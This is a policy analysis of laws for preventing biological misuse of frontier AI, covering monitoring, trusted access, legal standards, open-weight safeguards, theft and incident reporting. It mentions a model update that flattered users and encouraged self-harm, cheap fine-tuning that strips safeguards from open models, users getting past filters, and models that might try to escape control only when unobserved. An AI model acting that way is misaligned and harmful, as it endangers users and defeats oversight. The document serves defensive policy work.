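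Monitoring can also reveal suspicious behaviour that no single question would show. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which relays reporting by The New York Times, describes a group of researchers who got around geographic restrictions and concealed the purpose of their work. Anthropic cut them off without knowing whether they were trying to develop a weapon. Such evidence may be enough for a company to drop a customer, though not for a conviction.

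A developer has to store conversations to compare them, and people tell models about their illnesses, their families and their employers' secrets. A law that requires monitoring should therefore also limit it. The law could let staff read a conversation only after an automated system flags it, require the developer to delete unflagged conversations after a fixed period, and ban the use of stored records for advertising. Police would need a warrant to get records that the developer had not referred to them.

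Anthropic has designed a more private system for businesses, called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer keeps the records in cloud storage that it controls, and by default its own staff do any human review. This suits a bank, but a small, unvetted biology company could be a front for the people the review is meant to find. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026 and to let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without data retention until then. A law requiring monitoring would have to specify whether either arrangement complies. It could accept self-review from vetted customers and require an outside reviewer for flagged biology conversations at other companies.

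Compulsory monitoring could also weaken prosecutions in the United States. Constitutional limits on searches apply to the government, not to private companies, but if a statute orders a company to search, a court might treat the company as the government's agent. Federal law on child abuse images avoids this problem by requiring companies to report the images they find but not to search for them. An AI law could instead require a level of protection and let developers decide how much monitoring they need to achieve it.

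### Verified access for scientists

If the safeguards on a public model block most advanced biology, scientists need another way to use AI for that work. In a trusted-access scheme, the developer checks who an applicant is and then relaxes some of the safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and biologists can apply for Mythos 5.1 through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic set up the programme with the US government, and at launch only American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1.

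OpenAI at first offered its specialised GPT-Rosalind models only to business customers in the United States, but eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply for access since 11 September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers, Discovery and Research. The company monitors Discovery customers more strictly, although their models are less capable, and moving up to Research requires a further review. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free access for defensive work such as disease surveillance.

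**Trusted-access schemes for biology**

| Scheme | What users get | Who can apply | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Mythos 5.1, with safeguards designed for professional research | Life scientists; US organisations first | Vetting of people and organisations |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI's mainline models for approved biology work | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, research purpose, internal controls |
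| GPT-Rosalind Discovery | An older Rosalind model for everyday science | Business customers; a separate plan covers US university labs | Organisation's identity, intended use |
| GPT-Rosalind Research | The most capable Rosalind models | Organisations that pass a further review | As for Discovery, plus additional review |

An applicant for GPT-Rosalind passes a government ID check and gives OpenAI basic information about the business. Approval covers only internal research by named users, so a customer may not build a public product on the model. The contract in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which covers the mainline models, is more demanding. OpenAI asks about channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and background checks where appropriate. The customer must name someone to watch for insider threats, report any suspected misuse within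 24 hours, and cover OpenAI's costs if a third party sues over use that broke the terms.

A large drug company probably does most of this already, but a professor with four students may have no one to put in charge of insider threats. Laboratories at US universities can apply for GPT-Rosalind through a separate plan, which doesn't let them connect their own software to the model. A university laboratory outside the US would need a business agreement. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

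These checks would stop an impostor more reliably than a qualified scientist with bad intentions, and someone could bypass them by stealing a colleague's password. Developers should therefore keep some monitoring of vetted users and continue to block help that no legitimate project needs.

The strictness of the checks could depend on what the user wants to do. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts these tools into four levels of risk. Anyone may download a tool at the lowest level. At the second level, the developer checks the user's email address and affiliation with a suitable institution. At the third, it also confirms the user's identity and looks for signs of scientific work, such as publications. For the most dangerous tools, it examines the project itself, for example by reading the grant documents or calling one of the user's colleagues.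 If people can use the tool only through the developer's own service, the requirements drop by one level, because the developer can watch for misuse.

The same approach would work for a general-purpose model. Users could ask questions from a biology course without any check. They might need an institutional email address to get advice on a failed experiment with an ordinary laboratory organism, and they would need a documented project to get help with modifying a dangerous virus.

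### Who decides which scientists qualify

At present, companies decide who gets access. OpenAI's biology contract lets it suspend access at its "sole discretion" and without a refund. A developer also has a commercial reason to approve its largest customers first. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy often favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. One of the experts they interviewed wanted a person, not just an automated check, to evaluate applicants' information.

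A government could instead decide who gets access, as it already does for people who work with listed organisms. But the export order against Fable 5 shows how easily officials can turn a security measure into a test of nationality, which would exclude many scientists working in American laboratories. An official list of approved biologists would also give an administration power over researchers who criticise it.

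Dividing the work would be better. An agency could publish the criteria, and universities and companies could vouch for their own staff. Developers could then apply the criteria within a deadline and give written reasons for any refusal, which applicants could appeal to someone outside the company. Every developer should accept the same verification, so that a small laboratory doesn't have to repeat the paperwork for each model. Similarly, Carter and Butchello favour shared platforms for biological AI tools because many academic developers lack the staff to check users themselves.

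### Naming measures or setting a level of performance

The simplest way to require safeguards is to list specific measures, such as a filter on answers, records of flagged conversations and identity checks for advanced biology. A regulator can easily see whether a developer has them. But a developer could comply with a bad filter, and the list would soon be out of date. For example, Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology filter about two months after the model's release.

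A law could instead set a level of performance and let developers choose how to reach it. Independent experts would attack the finished product, with all its safeguards on, and the developer would pass if few enough attacks succeeded. To show with 95% confidence that a given type of attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 separate attempts without a success, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such attempts. The results apply only to methods the testers tried, so the agency would have to repeat the tests as new methods appeared.

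A performance standard also needs a limit on wrongly blocked requests. Otherwise a developer could meet the standard by blocking all biology requests, which is close to what Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5. The agency could give the developer a second set of questions from working biologists and require useful answers to most of them, either from the public model or through a trusted-access scheme open to applicants.

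Of these approaches, requiring a performance level is probably better for the largest developers. The agency would publish the pass marks, and Congress could add a few specific measures that are unlikely to become outdated, such as keeping records of flagged conversations.

### A duty of care

Some members of Congress prefer a general standard that leaves the details to officials and courts. In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Developers would have to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their products, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The commerce secretary could demand proof that developers had taken reasonable steps and send government auditors to test products, according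 to Rozen (2026) in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*. The negotiators had not published the bill's text, and Rozen could not determine what would count as "reasonable".

American courts have long experience with that word. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand suggested that a precaution is required if its cost is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Courts seldom calculate these amounts, but the formula shows how a duty of care could apply to a small chance of mass death.

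Suppose a model without a biology filter creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. That is 1,000 expected deaths a year. US agencies value preventing a death at roughly $13 million when they assess regulations, so the expected harm is $13 billion a year. If a filter costs $100 million a year, including the value of the research it obstructs, and removes 90% of the risk, it prevents $11.7 billion in expected harm each year, so leaving it out would be unreasonable.

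Nobody can measure that 1 in 1,000 chance, but a court or regulator might not need to, because this filter is worth its cost at any yearly chance above about 1 in 117,000. When a safeguard is cheap and the possible harm is enormous, people who disagree widely about the probability can still agree that the safeguard is reasonable. They would disagree much more about an expensive measure, such as withdrawing the model.

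Courts also look at what similar companies do. If every other leading developer filters biology requests, one that doesn't will struggle to defend itself. This comparison works less well when the whole industry is careless. A court can find an entire industry's practice unreasonable, but it would probably do so only after an attack, when the danger looks obvious in hindsight. The power to demand proof in advance is therefore the most valuable part of the Senate proposal, because it lets officials object before an attack.

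Because the standard is vague, developers can't know in advance which safeguards are sufficient. Congress could reduce this uncertainty by presuming that a developer that passes the agency's current attack tests has taken reasonable steps against biological misuse. The presumption should end if the developer learns of a serious weakness and doesn't fix it.

### Benefits that outweigh the risk

The July text of the FRONTIER Act, before the U.S. House of Representatives, uses a different general standard, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer would meet this standard if its safeguards ensure that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Licensed independent verification organisations would apply the standard to the very large developers.

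The test compares a model's total benefits with its total risk, whereas a duty of care compares the cost of each safeguard with the harm it prevents. The difference matters because a leading model's benefits are so large. Suppose the model in the example produces $50 billion in benefits a year. Without the filter, its expected harm is $13 billion, so the model passes and the developer doesn't have to add the filter.

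**Whether each standard requires the $100 million filter**

| Yearly chance of the attack | Expected harm without the filter | Harm the filter prevents | Duty of care | FRONTIER Act test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $130 billion | $117 billion | Required | Required |
| 1 in 1,000 | $13 billion | $11.7 billion | Required | Not required |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1.3 billion | $1.17 billion | Required | Not required |
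| 1 in 1 million | $13 million | $11.7 million | Not required | Not required |

In this example, the FRONTIER Act test requires the filter only if the yearly chance of an attack exceeds about 1 in 260. The more useful a model is for writing software, the more biological risk the test allows, even though removing that risk would not make the model worse at writing software.

The bill also doesn't specify whether a reviewer should count all of a model's benefits or only those it adds to what rival models already offer, which may be few. A reviewer who knows biology and computer security may have no expertise in forecasting economic benefits, and would probably rely on the developer's estimate. In a comparison of expected values, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths counts the same as 1,000 certain deaths. Many people would consider the first much worse, since a society can recover from 1,000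 deaths more easily than from a million. A reviewer could give extra weight to the largest disasters, but the bill doesn't require it.

Under the July text, a developer that failed the test would have to describe how it intended to respond to the reviewer's recommendations. It could be penalized for not sending that description or for lying in it, but failing the test would not in itself lead to a fine. The Under Secretary's regulations might also require corrective action.

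Comparing a model's total benefits with its total risks is still useful for deciding whether it should be available at all, because withholding it would forfeit all those benefits. For choosing safeguards, Congress should add a requirement to adopt any measure that would prevent expected harm substantially greater than the burden it imposes, including the burden on legitimate research. Reviewers could then weigh the value of unrestricted help with dangerous viruses against the risk of giving that help to unvetted people, without counting the model's usefulness for writing software.

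## Rules for models whose weights anyone can download

Filters, account monitoring and identity checks work only while a model runs on servers that its developer controls. Once the developer publishes the weights, it loses these controls and can't correct mistakes in copies people have already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of one model after an update began flattering users and encouraging self-harm. It couldn't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

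People who have the weights can also fine-tune the model, training it further on material they choose. A rule for the developer can therefore do little good after the weights are published. The developer could not meet a duty to fix problems later or to cut off dangerous users.

### How well built-in protections last

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is the least durable safeguard. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China (2026) says that a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese model. Developers can also try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, but several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer have usually restored it.

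Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works better, because the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8–9% of the total. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents during the last stage of training and cleared nearly half of them. This filtering used less than 1% of the training compute.

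The models trained on filtered data did about as well on general knowledge as one trained on unfiltered data. On harmless questions used as stand-ins for weapons knowledge, they did no better than chance in the harder of two formats. The protection withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier protections had.

That is a large relative improvement, but such an attack is still cheap. The fine-tuning used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, and the computing for one run costs about $50 by a later estimate. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can do this much could easily do more. They think the real obstacle may be getting good training material, since the research dataset they used, with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make.

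A filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user supplies or that it finds with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a model would add little, because the user could have searched without it. The study by Zhang and colleagues suggests otherwise, since much of a model's value to beginners seemed to come from finding and explaining the right source. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood a combination of attacks.

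Results elsewhere are mixed. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, and that developers publish too little about their methods for outsiders to compare them. Dropping whole documents can remove too much useful text, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, actively suppressed a subject during training. Restoring that knowledge to their 1-billion-parameter model took over 20 times as much fine-tuning as restoring it to a model protected by filtering alone. They used ordinary medical text as the forbidden subject, so the result may not carry over to weapons knowledge. Even if it did, a twentyfold increase would raise the cost of a $50 attack to only $1,000.

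Filtering training data seems to protect biological AI tools even less. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. The filtered models were worse at tasks involving viral proteins and almost unchanged on others, and the gap grew with model size. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the largest model's performance for under $80, using about 0.4% of its original training compute. Most of the loss was on viruses outside the team's list of pathogens of concern, so the average overstates the protection against the pathogens on that list. Chan and colleagues describe a similar result for Evo 2, whose developers had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers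 fine-tuned it on such viruses and gave it a modest ability to recognise variants that evade immunity.

### How current laws treat open release

None of the EU's rules, SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act forbids developers from publishing weights. The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk. Signatories of the Code of Practice agree to account for how they will release a model when choosing its protections, and to make those protections robust against fine-tuning.

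Under SB 53, letting outsiders copy or modify a model counts as deploying it, so a developer that publishes weights must also publish a transparency report. The text of the FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House of Representatives has the same rule. It also lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", so a company that releases the weights of a previously closed model would probably have to publish a new report.

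The bill's emergency orders would cover modified versions of a model, and later models trained largely on its outputs. But an order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them, so an order would be of little use unless it came before the developer published the weights.

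**How three measures treat open weights**

| Measure | Publishing weights | Versions modified by others | Unreleased weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Allowed; full duties if the model poses systemic risk | Modifier normally has duties only after using a third of the original compute | Developer must secure them until it publishes or deletes them |
| SB 53 | Allowed, with a transparency report | Not covered, unless the modifier is itself a frontier developer | Framework must address security; theft is reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
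| FRONTIER Act | Allowed, with a transparency report, unless an emergency order stops it | An order against the original model can extend to them | Framework must address security; theft is reportable within 72 hours |

None of the three covers someone who spends $5,000 removing a model's safeguards and shares the result. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have made the original developer responsible for modified versions unless the modifier had used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. That would have discouraged open release altogether, because no developer can control what strangers do. A narrower rule could forbid people to knowingly distribute a covered model whose biological safeguards have been removed, with an exception for registered researchers. It wouldn't stop anyone from removing safeguards privately, but it would make ready-made versions harder to find.

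### What a law could require before release

The most useful requirement is to test an open-weight model as if all its safeguards were gone. Besides switching off refusals and adding tools, as in any thorough test, the testers would fine-tune the model on relevant material before measuring what it can do. Developers can afford this, since even $1 million of testing is less than 1% of the $133 million computing bill in the earlier example of a model just under the American threshold. The law could also use this test to give developers credit for filtering their training data, because a model whose filter worked will score low even after fine-tuning. A legal duty to filter would be weaker, since a developer could meet it with a bad filter. Developers would need to know the standard early, because they can't filter the data after training.

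Regulators then have to decide what to compare the result with. Suppose that models already available for download raise a beginner's chance of success from 5% to 6%, and a new one would raise it to 6.5%. If each of five releases adds half a point to the one before, the chance reaches 8.5% without any single release looking serious. A fixed baseline, such as the 2023 models that Anthropic uses for its novel-weapons threshold, avoids this by counting the total increase. Regulators could refuse the release of any model above a set level of danger, measured from that baseline, unless an equally dangerous model were already public. Under that exception, one developer's release could clear the way for others that are just as dangerous, but blocking a near-copy of a model that anyone can already download would protect nobody.

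A law could also delay the release of weights. A developer might offer the model through its own service for six months, with filters and monitoring, and release the weights only if nothing alarming happened. Staged release would show how people try to misuse the model, though not what they could do after fine-tuning it. It would also give other defences time to take effect, such as the new federal rules on DNA screening, which will not be fully in force until October 2027. The delay would be a considerable burden on developers, because a six-month-old model may have lost most of its appeal.

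Governments could also regulate hosting services. Sites that distribute weights could remove models that a regulator had banned, but the House Homeland Security Committee notes that people can rename a model and build it into other products, so a search by name would miss many copies. Companies that run open models for paying customers could do more, since they can filter questions much as a developer does. Many users need such a service because large models require so much hardware. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters fills 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. However, a determined user could rent those chips for about $52 an hour, at the $4 per chip that Maiwald and colleagues assume, and run the model without a filter. Requiring hosting companies to filter questions would therefore mostly stop casual misuse, though renting chips does leave a record with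 the cloud provider.

Forbidding open release above a capability threshold would protect more than any of these, but it would also give up more of the benefits of open models. Outsiders can examine an open model in ways they can't examine a closed one. The release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, let independent researchers do safety work on a system close to the frontier, and O'Brien and colleagues published their own models so that others could study filtering. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company, and small firms can build products without depending on a few large suppliers. A ban therefore needs strong evidence, which the test without safeguards could provide.

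### Chinese models and the reach of national law

The strongest open-weight models come from China, so an American ban on open release would not keep capable models away from attackers. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, outscored virologists by a wide margin in Reflection's comparison. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that a newer Zhipu model can attack computer systems about as well as a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. In biology, the gap between Chinese and American models could be longer or shorter.

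A ban could also push more ordinary users towards Chinese models. The committee's investigators looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They found that American companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leaders, and that no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance. The committee warned that removing the models later would take years and cost billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Another bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*). If American open models become the strongest available, the argument that a ban would achieve nothing will no longer hold, and the case for testing them before release will be stronger.

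National law can reach foreign developers to some extent. The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and the Commission can order it to withdraw the model. If a developer clearly excludes the EU market, a business that builds the model into a product for that market takes on the developer's duties instead.

The FRONTIER Act covers developers operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", which probably includes a Chinese company that offers its weights to Americans. But the heavier duties depend partly on how much a developer has spent on AI, and the bill counts only spending in that commerce. "Foreign commerce" normally means trade between the United States and other countries, so salaries paid in Beijing might not count. A very large Chinese developer could then avoid the duty to have a safety framework. Congress could fix this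 by counting spending worldwide. It would still be difficult to collect a fine from a company with no American assets, so restrictions on American hosts and business users may be more effective. Neither fines nor these restrictions would stop an attacker who downloads the model from a foreign site.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public inside China and largely exclude developers that only publish weights for people abroad. In 2024, a Chinese standards committee issued a voluntary framework that advises developers to exclude sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training. GLM-5.2's virology score suggests that this advice has not kept much relevant knowledge out of the model. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.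 Such a restriction could reduce the supply of open weights more than any American law.

The American government has some indirect influence over the knowledge in Chinese models. The committee says major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. A closed model that withholds dangerous biology from unverified users also withholds it from these collectors. An agreement between the two governments to test open models for biological risk before release would do more. Both have an interest in it because an epidemic would spread across borders.

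### Protecting weights from theft

A thief who copies a closed model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters and can also publish the weights. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both require large developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights, but neither sets a minimum level of security. The EU Code requires security against insiders as well as outsiders. It exempts models less capable than one already available for download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little by stealing one.

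RAND has proposed five levels of security for weights. The lowest would stop amateurs, the third would stop criminal groups and many insiders, and the highest is meant to withstand the most determined operations by the most capable states. A law could require something like the third level for any model that reaches a biological threshold. Requiring the highest would be premature, because it may not yet be achievable and because states gain less from a stolen model than a small group would. However, a state could pass the weights on or lose control of them.

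One simple precaution is for the company to limit outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter is a one-terabyte file, which takes a little over two hours to copy at a billion bits per second. At 1% of that speed, copying takes more than nine days, which gives staff time to notice it.

Under California's SB 53, developers must report the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. This is a serious flaw because biological weapons take time to make, so the state might learn of a theft only after an attack. California should adopt the FRONTIER Act's rule, which requires a report within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that a theft has occurred, whether or not anyone has been harmed.

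### Controlling the most sensitive biological data

Filtering training data protects a model only as long as attackers can't get the data the developer removed. For proteins, most of that data is already public, which is why Maiwald and colleagues could undo their own filtering so easily. They conclude that governments may also need to control access to the models or the data.

Their results give some support to narrow controls. In their second-largest model, leaving out proteins from viruses that infect humans (about 0.1% of the data) had more than 60% of the effect of leaving out all viral proteins and their close relatives (about 5%). The models also learned little about an excluded virus family from the other families. Controls on a small share of the data could therefore limit what a tool can do without hindering work in the rest of biology. In one test, however, further training on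 permitted data restored part of the lost ability.

*Securing dual-use pathogen data of concern* (Bloomfield et al., 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on how much each kind of data would add to a model's dangerous abilities. Most data would remain open, and the restrictions would become stricter at each level. Scientists must already apply to use many collections of human genetic data, because someone could identify the donors.

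Controls like these work much better for new data than for old, because nobody can recall a public database that thousands of laboratories have copied. The best candidates are new measurements of how particular changes make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Sequences of viruses already in circulation should probably stay open, since laboratories need them within days of an outbreak to design tests and vaccines. A government could begin by making graded access a condition of its grants, though this would not cover privately funded data, just as NSTM-6 does not cover private DNA orders.

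In September 2026 OpenAI endorsed three bills on biological data: the Scale Biology Act, the Web of Biological Data Act and the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act. CINA Radio's *OpenAI Backs Bills In US Congress On AI, Biological Weapon Threats* (2026) presents them as a response to the danger of weapons. But the names of the last two match proposals that the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, made in 2025 to help American biotechnology compete with China's. The commission wanted the Energy Department to build a Web of Biological Data, a single entry point where researchers could find high-quality data, and NIST to set standards that would make biological data ready for use in AI.

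Bills that follow those proposals would mainly supply more and better training data. That could speed up the development of drugs and vaccines, but it is not a safeguard. Neither the Scale Biology Act's title nor OpenAI's endorsement is evidence that any of the three bills restricts dangerous data. Congress could add graded access to the Web of Biological Data, because a single entry point would allow identity checks before the most sensitive collections are released. Without such checks, the system could make the material that developers filter out of their models easier to find.

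## Reporting, audits and orders to stop

Safeguards can fail months after a model's release, and the developer is usually the first to know. A government can respond only if the developer reports the failure or an outsider can see the company's records, and only if the law lets officials restrict the model.

### What developers must report

California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all require developers to report a "critical safety incident". The FRONTIER Act's text before the U.S. House of Representatives lists four kinds: unauthorised access to model weights, including theft; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true; loss of control of a model; and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California's list is similar, but theft and loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. New York's amended act follows California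 on the main definitions.

The deadlines differ more. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the copy of SB 53 on CounselStack. New York gives them 72 hours from when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred, according to the text on the State Senate's website. The FRONTIER Act has the same 72-hour rule, with reports going to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Under all three, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or a similar authority.

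The EU Code of Practice gives developers five days to send the AI Office a first report on a serious security breach, such as the theft of model weights, ten days to report a death and 15 to report other serious harm to health. There is no minimum number of victims.

After a biological attack, police might need weeks to identify the attacker and longer to find the attacker's conversations with a model. Reporting deadlines start only when the developer learns of the incident, so whether the deadline is 72 hours or 15 days may matter less than that earlier delay. The length of the deadline matters more for a theft, which the developer may notice the same day.

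The public will learn little from these reports. California's transparency measures do not provide full public visibility (CalMatters, 2025). The state's emergency office must publish a yearly summary without company names, and the first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's summaries begin a year later. The reports themselves are exempt from New York's public records law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Some secrecy is reasonable, as it is for safety frameworks.

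### Attempts that fail and help that leaks

A warning about biological misuse is most useful if it comes before anyone is hurt. The table shows what a developer would have to report in five cases, each involving either a user who wants to make a biological weapon or a thief who wants to sell the model.

**Whether the developer must report**

| Event | SB 53 and RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act | EU Code |
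|---|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks the user, and the developer closes the account | No | No | No |
| The user gets past the filter and receives detailed help, but has not attacked anyone | No | No | Not as an incident, but the developer may have to update its report on the model |
| A thief copies the weights without hurting anyone | No | Within 72 hours | Within 5 days |
| An attack using the model's help seriously injures 30 people | No | No | Within 15 days |
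| An attack using the model's help seriously injures 60 people | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |

The second row shows the most serious gap. A developer could discover that its model had spent three weeks helping someone with a weapon and not have to tell any American authority. The FRONTIER Act's definition of an incident covers harm, theft, loss of control and deception, but not a model that an outsider has tricked. By contrast, the new federal policy requires a DNA supplier to report a suspicious order it cannot resolve, even if it never ships the order.

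Near misses are also the only events common enough to learn from. Suppose a model gives serious biological help to 20 malicious users a year, and one case in 500 leads to an attack. If developers reported only attacks, an agency would receive one report every 25 years on average. Reports of all cases of serious help would probably let the agency notice within months if a faulty update doubled their number.

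The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in 2025, came closer to covering such cases. Its definition of a safety incident included a critical failure of a developer's controls, or unauthorised use of a model, if either gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendment dropped that wording.

Developers can fairly object that having to report every blocked question would overwhelm the agency. In the earlier example of 10 million biology conversations, the filter flagged about 10,000 a month, nearly all of them innocent. A workable rule would require developers to report within 72 hours any confirmed case in which a user obtained help that the safety framework forbids the model to give. Every three months, they would also report how many accounts they had closed for suspected weapons work, without naming the users.

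A reporting duty can also discourage a developer from looking for misuse. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, makes a related point about models that escape their developer's control. Mandatory reports push companies to train models that don't try to escape, but the number of reports would also fall if models learned to try only when nobody was watching. Similarly, a developer could report less biological misuse by monitoring fewer conversations. The agency would therefore need to know how much each developer monitors to interpret the figures.

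### Telling the police about a user

None of these measures requires a developer to report a suspicious user to the police before a critical safety incident has occurred. This includes the 24-hour rule, which applies only to events that meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

Federal law on stored communications lets a service provider voluntarily give the authorities a customer's messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure. It is unclear whether that law covers every AI service. A plot that still needs a year of laboratory work might not count as an emergency, although a year's notice would be very valuable to investigators.

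Congress could settle this by requiring developers to refer a user to the FBI when human reviewers conclude, after checking the whole account, that the user is probably trying to make a weapon. In the earlier example, about ten cases a month passed both checks. The duty should apply only to what the developer has already found, since compulsory searches could weaken a prosecution. The law would also have to protect developers from lawsuits over honest mistakes and require the FBI to delete records of people it clears.

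### Protecting employees who raise concerns

An employee may know that a developer has ignored a bad test result or failed to report an incident. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they go to the authorities with a reasonable belief that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

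This leaves out many people who would notice a biological problem. A software engineer who sees the biology filter fail may not have risk assessment in their job description. Amendments also removed protection for contractors, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. That omission is significant for biology because developers often hire outside virologists to write questions and grade a model's answers.

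New York's final law has no whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has none either. The bill lets any member of the public send the Under Secretary a confidential report of an incident, so an employee could send one. But it wouldn't stop the company from firing that employee, and the Under Secretary has to review only reports from developers. Signatories of the EU Code promise not to retaliate against workers who raise concerns with the authorities.

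A federal whistleblower law should protect contractors and former employees as well as current staff, whatever their job. It also needs to give them a secure way to pass on sensitive evidence. If someone sent a model's dangerous answers to a newspaper as proof, they would spread the information they were worried about.

### Checking compliance and judging adequacy

An outside reviewer can check whether a developer did what its framework promised, or judge whether the framework is good enough. If a framework promises only to test whether a model helps beginners make biological weapons, and the developer runs that test carefully, a compliance audit would find no problem. A reviewer judging the framework itself could object that it doesn't test whether the model helps trained biologists.

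Compliance is easier to audit than adequacy, because the auditor compares records with written promises, and two competent auditors should usually agree. But the audit is only as demanding as the developer's framework, so auditing compliance gives developers another reason to promise little. Adequacy is closer to what the public wants to know, but auditing it requires judging evidence that experts dispute.

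California considered requiring compliance audits but dropped them. According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required one every year, starting in 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. New York also removed audits from its final law. Illinois kept them in SB 315, which from 1 January 2028 will require large frontier developers to have an outside auditor check whether they follow their frameworks.

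California's SB 813, of September 2026, covers independent verification organisations, which judge whether a developer's protections are adequate. AB 1405, of the same month, covers the enrolment and conduct of AI auditors. Enrolment would make it easier to discipline a dishonest auditor, but it would not show that an auditor can judge the quality of a virology test.

The FRONTIER Act uses both kinds of review. Every large developer would have to undergo a yearly compliance audit and publish a redacted report within 30 days. The report would describe any material departures from the framework and assess the company's internal controls. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation.

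### How the verification organisations would work

An applicant for a licence must show the Under Secretary that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan that sets out its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it would prescribe corrections. The Under Secretary would set up procedures for expert panels on particular risks to advise on licences. A biology panel could reject an applicant that planned to rely on multiple-choice questions.

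The developer must give the organisation timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and the organisation must disclose any material limits on that access. At least every six months, the organisation sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot formally review it before the government sees it. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will respond, and the organisation has another seven days to say whether the response is adequate.

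If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the organisation must send a supplemental report within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.

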